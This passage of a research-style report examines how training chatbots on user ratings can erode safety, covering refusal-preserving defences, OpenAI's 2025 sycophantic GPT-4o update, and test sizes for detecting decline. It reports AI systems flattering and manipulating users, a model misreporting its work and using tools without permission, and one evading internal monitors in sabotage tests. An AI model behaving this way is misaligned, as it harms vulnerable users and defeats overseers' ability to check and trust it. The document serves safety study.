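| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 23.7% | 51.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cost model | 41.6% | 76.7% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 22.0% | 45.9% | 68.6% |

RePO was safer by both measures, and its average helpfulness score rose slightly for both models, whereas Safe RLHF's fell. But GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. The cost model's figures look better partly because the policy was trained against it, though GPT-4 also judged a different set of prompts, which may explain some of the gap. RePO strongly penalizes harmful answers but does not guarantee their absence.

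Other researchers have tightened the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one method that requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. A developer could also count violations, so that a safe answer scores zero and can't offset a violation. But a 1% limit would still allow a model to behave badly towards a small group of users, as Williams and colleagues' models learned to do.

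### Restricting what may change

If refusals depend on particular parts of the model, a developer can try to keep those parts fixed during retraining. In 2025, Li, Yao and colleagues proposed freezing a small group of adjacent "safety layers", and Zhang and colleagues cite their work as evidence that freezing these layers can preserve much of a model's safety. But Cheruvu and colleagues could not reproduce the key results, because data was missing from the published files.

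Other methods protect the opening words of a refusal, which fine-tuning tends to change most. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents SafeHold, which preserves the original model's preferences between responses and reinforces refusals during training on code. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With SafeHold, the probability was 0.34–0.77 after the same fine-tuning. This is a large improvement under a severe test, but a response that opens with a refusal can still go on to help with the request.

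*RefusalGuard* protects a model's internal representations of refusal rather than the wording of its refusals. Its main test fine-tunes a model on 10 harmful examples. The test shows how little data can destabilise refusals, but it does not resemble retraining on a large volume of ordinary chats.

Another approach is to make refusals depend less on their first few words, by training on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues combined this with tailored refusals, Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses to 64% of requests, compared with 35% after ordinary safety training. Further fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rates to 79% and 61% respectively. The first model's rate rose less only because it was already higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that including harmful text before the refusal can teach the model to produce such text.

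Controlling training token by token can also damage the model. Cheruvu and colleagues tested StarDSS, which scores short segments of a response, then encourages safe segments and suppresses unsafe ones. On their conversations about abuse, prejudice and distress, the model still gave toxic replies 54% of the time. One training run failed, and even successful training left the model very poor at predicting ordinary replies. The team thinks the scoring model failed to recognise the toxic segments, so this kind of restriction can miss the same harmful text that a filter misses.

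### Spreading safety through the model

Protecting a few important parts of a model leaves its safety dependent on them. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to spread safety across more of the model. They first identified the neurons (individual computing units) whose activity differed most between harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones. They then switched these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, while using DPO to train the rest of the model to refuse. Finally, they switched the original neurons back on, so the model had both the old and the new means of refusing.

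An attacker with access to a model's weights can disable its refusals by finding and removing such neurons. This attack's score against Llama-3-8B fell from 0.81 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no useful harmful content and 1 means a fully successful attack. Prompts that disguised harmful requests also worked less often, although the training had not included any. The average success rate across ten disguising techniques fell from 48% to 18% for Llama-3-8B and from 69% to 27% for Qwen-3-4B.

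The side effects appear small. On two tests of everyday reasoning, Gemma-2-2B lost about two points and Llama-3-8B gained two or three. Llama's false refusals fell from 5% to 1%, while another defence, Deep Refusal, raised them to 48%. This comparison probably makes Addition by Subtraction look better than it is, because the test used 100 XSTest prompts and the training data included the other 150.

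Whether refusals survive when a company retrains its chatbot is an important question that has not yet been tested. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from their study, and removing neurons is very different from adjusting all the weights slightly on thousands of conversations. Refusals with several independent sources might survive retraining better, or the same updates might weaken all the sources at once.

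### Protections tested with real users

DataShield, DataRx, tailored refusals, RePO and Addition by Subtraction have results only from public datasets, which contain no ratings from a chatbot's current users. Most of the experiments involve a single update. The evidence from deployed systems is about simpler protections and rarely isolates their effect.

Training on safety examples has the best record with real conversations and helped both BlenderBot and *Tulu 3*. Meta also tested a separate safety reward with live users in its Love-reaction experiment, where violations rose slightly.

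*Optimus* includes a simulation that comes closer to repeated retraining. Language models posed as users and deliberately held toxic conversations with a chatbot, which then trained on them. Without a defence, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 55% of toxic messages. An earlier filter reduced this to 18%, and the full method of replacing replies and applying DPO reduced it to 0.6%. The chatbot was a version of BART, a model far smaller than today's assistants, and the simulation tested whether it would imitate harmful text, not whether it would learn to seek users' approval.

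Safety data barely reduced manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where harmful answers kept receiving higher ratings. Training on the Alpaca and Dolly examples doesn't reward harmful answers in this way. A company that trains on approval therefore can't assume that a protection will work just because it preserved refusals during training on those datasets.

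## What is checked before an updated model is released

Protections during training can fail, so developers also test an updated model before they release it. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but still released it even though it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. This is the clearest public case of a commercial chatbot getting worse after its developer added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward.

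### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. According to the post, staff often tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model. The training used supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

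The April update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and used fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

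Two changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a candid one on the primary reward, and that the thumbs reward and a second change each add 0.6 points to the flattering answer's score. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 points with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both, so reinforcement learning makes flattery more common.

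OpenAI had given a simpler explanation a few days earlier in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user might give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan before trying to run the business.

### Why the review did not stop it

The update went through four kinds of check.

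| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Passed |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

At OpenAI, only the safety evaluations could automatically block a release, and they mostly covered attempts to misuse the model. The company also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

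In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

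The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users too extravagantly. OpenAI released HH anyway, and later wrote that it had been wrong to give the positive results from users more weight than the testers' doubts.

The A/B test was poorly suited to settling this disagreement because thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and a measure of success in the test. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the higher ratings would have counted as an improvement. Return visits are a different measure, but flattery can raise those too, as Cheng and colleagues found when they asked people which model they would use again.

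OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

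That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was also sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### More flattery, but no evidence of lost refusals

OpenAI reported that the April version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Safety training is also supposed to prevent this kind of harmful conduct. But neither of OpenAI's posts gives a violation rate, so they don't show whether the model also answered harmful requests more often. The blocking tests suggest that any increase was not dramatic.

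The case also doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI itself is more cautious, naming several changes that "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, the company would have to train the same candidate without it and compare the two models, but its posts describe no such experiment.

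GG came before the additional thumbs reward and was still sycophantic, so that reward can't be the only source of the problem. The comparison is only partial because GG may have learned from ratings in some other way. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it normally uses thumbs ratings to shape its models. The evidence is consistent with the update worsening an existing tendency to flatter.

This history also limits what the rollback could achieve. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for harm that happened over several months.

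### From OpenAI's promises to its later launch tests

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce small updates and their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release.

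One outside expert told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Researchers who found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to apologise called for "behavioral" audits of sycophancy before models are released, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

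The promised sycophancy test appeared in August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published at the model's launch. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling those of real users and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

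The reduction is large, but models usually improve on scores they are trained to improve. The A/B figures are stronger evidence because they come from a random sample of answers to real users, although an automated judge could miss the same problems there as in training. The comparison was also with the most recent GPT-4o rather than HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, so HH's score is unknown.

Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A developer in this position has a reason to bring back some warmth, and a sycophancy test will help only if a bad result can outweigh good engagement figures.

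That same month, OpenAI published tests of an updated default model, including a new set on emotional reliance. More than 170 mental health experts had advised on the work, and OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can be sycophantic without encouraging emotional reliance, for example by praising a bad business plan.

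Sycophancy is less visible in the 2026 cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's August update, has no heading for it in its table of contents. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for deceiving users about coding work and about a broken search tool, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test before each launch, but without published scores, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

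The promise to block releases over behaviour had a visible result in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

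None of the reports connects these faults to user feedback, but the case is relevant because OpenAI withheld a more capable model over its behaviour in tests, whereas in 2025, despite its testers' doubts, it had released a model that users liked. In 2026, though, the company had tests for the faults. It is harder to know how it would now treat a fault like HH's, which a few testers sensed but no test measured.

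### Comparing each version with the last

OpenAI's system cards also report how well successive models avoid giving answers that the company's policies forbid. By the time of GPT-5, recent models scored almost perfectly on an older test, so it could no longer detect small changes. OpenAI replaced it with harder conversations modelled on real traffic, which it calls Production Benchmarks.

On these tests, GPT-5's fast model was significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests about illicit activity, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI reviewed the sexual content by hand, judged the violations to be minor, and released the model, promising to improve both areas.

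OpenAI attributes the gains on illicit requests to "safe completions", a form of safety training based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request looks malicious. A model trained this way can give general information where an older one would have refused outright. Its refusal and violation rates may therefore both fall, which is another reason to measure them separately.

The next table, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), shows the share of test conversations in which each version avoided a forbidden answer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous production model.

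| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 95.7% |
| Hate | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Gore | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3%* |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6%* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% |

The last row shows how comparing a model only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. The score fell with every version, by 1.6, 6.3 and 3.5 percentage points. The final drop was not significant on its own, so it has no asterisk, but the total fall since GPT-5.1 was 11.4 points. OpenAI's table does at least include the older models, so readers can see the trend.

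The decline did not continue. According to the August card, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant later in May raised the score in this category from 82.9% to 99.1%. The June update scored 93.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the August model, scored 92.2%. OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these changes to user feedback, so the scores show how well its tests track a model's safety but don't show why that safety changed.

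The two cards give different scores for the same model, GPT-5.5 Instant, because OpenAI's test sets, graders and policies change. Its gore score, for example, was 70.3% in May and 60.4% in August. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across cards. To measure long-term drift, a developer has to keep old versions and rerun them on the current test, as OpenAI did in August with models going back to GPT-5.3 Instant.

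The choice of test conversations can also bias the comparison. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it can make a new model look safer than it is. For example, an old model might fail on 20 of 1,000 prompts and a new one on 40, with ten failures in common. If the test contains only the old model's 20 failures, the new model fails on ten of them and seems much safer, even though it fails twice as often across all 1,000 prompts.

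OpenAI acknowledges this effect in one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. Attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. An attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half of the prompts, which tests whether Astra can also resist unfamiliar attacks. The comparison with older models is still unfair, so a developer looking for erosion also needs prompts chosen without regard to which model fails on them.

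### How many prompts a test needs

Even an unbiased test can miss erosion if it uses too few prompts. If the old version refuses 98% of harmful requests and the candidate refuses 96%, the violation rate has doubled. But in a test of 100 prompts, that means about four harmful answers instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To choose the number of prompts, a developer sets two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting a change that is real. If each version answers its own set of prompts, the number of prompts per version is roughly

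n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. A difference of 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, and the additional 0.84 ensures that 80% of tests will exceed that threshold. For 98% and 96%, the square bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058 and the denominator is 0.02² = 0.0004. The result is 7.84 × 145, or about 1,140 prompts per version.

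| True fall in refusals | Prompts per version | Expected violations, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| From 98% to 97% | 3,820 | 76 and 115 |
| From 98% to 96% | 1,140 | 23 and 46 |
| From 98% to 94% | 370 | 7 and 22 |

With 500 prompts per version, the developer would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the fall from 98% to 96%.

Giving both versions the same prompts makes the test more sensitive. OpenAI does this in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two versions differ. Suppose that on 500 shared prompts, the candidate complies with 13 that the old model refused and refuses three that the old model complied with, so the refusal rate falls from 98% to 96%. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time, so the fall is significant. With separate prompts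 for each version, the same refusal rates would give a probability of about 6%, which the developer would not count as significant.

Some of OpenAI's categories appear to be far smaller than 500 conversations. The extremism scores in the two cards exactly match a set of 53, where 94.3% is 50 conversations, 92.5% is 49 and 90.6% is 48. If the set is that small, a decline isn't significant under McNemar's test unless the new model stops refusing in at least six conversations and starts refusing in none, a drop of at least 11 percentage points. GPT-5.5 Instant's drop from 100% to 94.3% would be three conversations.

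A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that nothing changed. OpenAI sometimes claims more than its figures support, as when it wrote that GPT-5's nonsignificant declines "can be attributed to natural noise". They may be noise, but a modest loss of safety would also be nonsignificant in a small test.

False alarms become more likely as a developer tests more categories. If a developer tests eight categories at the 5% level and the model's behavior hasn't changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, assuming the results are independent. Repeating the test on fresh prompts can distinguish a false alarm from a real decline.

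A developer can also release an update only if the test rules out a fall in the refusal rate of more than, say, two percentage points, rather than blocking it only if the test shows a decline. If both versions truly refuse 98% of requests, the test needs about 770 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of approving the update. Under this rule, testing with too few prompts delays safe updates rather than letting unsafe ones through.

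### Faults that affect few users

Testing a model on more ordinary prompts, in any realistic number, will not reveal a fault that appears only with certain people. For instance, Williams and colleagues' models learned to harm the 2% of simulated users whose approval they could win by doing so, while the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

Such groups can be a small share of users. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That is about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, but an A/B test of 10,000 people would include only about seven.

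Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful answers to these users from 2% to 10%. By the formula above, a developer needs about 135 of them per version to detect the rise. If the developer picked users at random, it would take roughly 190,000 per version to include that many, and the developer would still have to identify them. With simulated users, about 135 conversations per version are enough.

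Far more users may be vulnerable than show clear signs of illness. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most at risk and might make up 5% to 15% of the population. An ordinary A/B test would include many of these people, but average thumbs ratings would not reveal the harm if they liked the harmful answers.

OpenAI now runs targeted tests in which simulated users adapt to the model's replies during long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Length matters because a model's behavior can change as a conversation goes on. After the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

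In the August 2026 card, the share of acceptable messages in the self-harm test fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. But OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. It released the model and said it would continue monitoring and investigate the difference between the test and the trial with users.

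Both results could be accurate. OpenAI deliberately made its simulated users adversarial, so tests with them overstate how often the model fails in ordinary use. But conversations where it fails may also be too rare for an online test to detect. The GPT-4o update is a reason not to rely only on reassuring results from the average user.

These scores also measure the share of acceptable messages, not conversations. If 90.1% of messages are acceptable and each conversation contains ten, the share of conversations free of violations could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%, depending on how the failures are distributed. If failures were independent, it would be about 35%. For someone in distress, a single bad answer may matter more than the average score.

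Targeted tests can still miss the feature that triggers the behaviour, which in Williams and colleagues' simulations could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. For example, a test with distressed users would not reveal that a model flatters people who mention living alone. Testers therefore need to include a wide range of user histories and run the tests with memory switched on. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it generally does.

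### Safeguards outside the model

Chatbot providers can use an input classifier to block harmful requests before they reach the model, or an output classifier to block harmful answers before users see them. These classifiers protect users even if retraining has made the model less safe, but they can also hide the damage, as the filters on Meta's AI characters can.

Suppose an update raises the model's violation rate from 2% to 12%, and an output classifier blocks 95% of the harmful answers.

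| | Violation rate of the model | Violation rate that users see |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2% | 0.1% |
| After the update | 12% | 0.6% |

Testing the model alone on 500 harmful requests would produce about 10 violations before the update and 60 after. Testing the complete product on the same requests would produce none or one before and about three after, an increase that might not attract attention.

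The protection may also be weaker than the table's figures. A classifier might block 95% of familiar harmful answers but only half of the new ones that the update introduced. Users would then see harmful answers to 5.1% of harmful requests, not 0.6%. The classifier's past results with the old model can't show this weakness, because that model refused the requests that now get the new harmful answers.

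OpenAI runs its content tests on the model without these outside safeguards, to check that "the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". For example, GPT-5.5 Instant became significantly worse at avoiding forbidden sexual content. A test of the complete product might not have shown this decline, because OpenAI relied on an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from users.

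Whether that is acceptable depends on the fault, how well the outside safeguard works, and whether the safeguard is present everywhere the company offers the model. A classifier can recognise explicit text fairly easily, but flattery is much harder to detect because the same praise may be deserved in one conversation and harmful in another.

Classifiers also affect later training. If a classifier blocks a harmful answer, users cannot reward that answer with a thumbs-up. But if the company discards blocked conversations, it loses examples that could teach the model to refuse. The model could then become less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the product appears unchanged until someone finds a way past the classifier.

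User feedback can also alter a product's safety without changing the chat models. When GPT-5 launched, a router sent each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included which responses people preferred and when they switched models. The fast model was less safe on jailbreak prompts about illicit and nonviolent crime, avoiding unsafe answers 93.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the reasoning model.

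If users preferred quick answers and the router learned to send an extra 10% of these prompts to the fast model, the overall violation rate would rise by 0.6 percentage points. Testing each model separately would show no change, so a developer also has to test the router and the models together.

### What other developers have published

Meta's papers on Love reactions and AI characters describe how its teams used feedback, and the one on characters also describes the checks they ran before a release. But neither gives both a violation rate for harmful requests and the number of prompts used to measure it, so outsiders can't apply the calculation above to Meta's models.

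Anthropic's and Google's terms permit training on rated conversations, but they don't show that either company uses the ratings as a reward. Privacy notices don't normally describe launch tests or rollback plans, so the fact that these notices don't mention them is not evidence that the companies lack them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI didn't yet have one three years later. However, the existence of a test doesn't show whether a poor score would stop a release.

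How often a company retrains its model limits which checks it can run. An automated test with 1,140 prompts fits easily within Cursor's five-hour cycle. A company on that schedule can't give every version the kind of hands-on review that raised doubts about HH, but it could hold such reviews at intervals and compare the latest version with the last one reviewed.

### Release in stages

Some faults appear only in use, so developers can limit how many people use a new model at first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

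OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then restricted access before letting more employees use it as a coding agent. It also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

After release, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work that uses tools for signs of misalignment. This may catch an agent that exceeds its instructions. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A monitor for misbehaving agents might also miss a chatbot that had become too agreeable.

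For HH, public ridicule was the most effective form of monitoring. It worked within two days because the flattery was obvious to almost everyone. A change that pleased most users or affected only a few would produce fewer complaints, and the model might stay in use for months while its conversations and ratings accumulated in the logs. A developer that withdraws such a model should also exclude or relabel that data, or the next version could learn the same behaviour from it.
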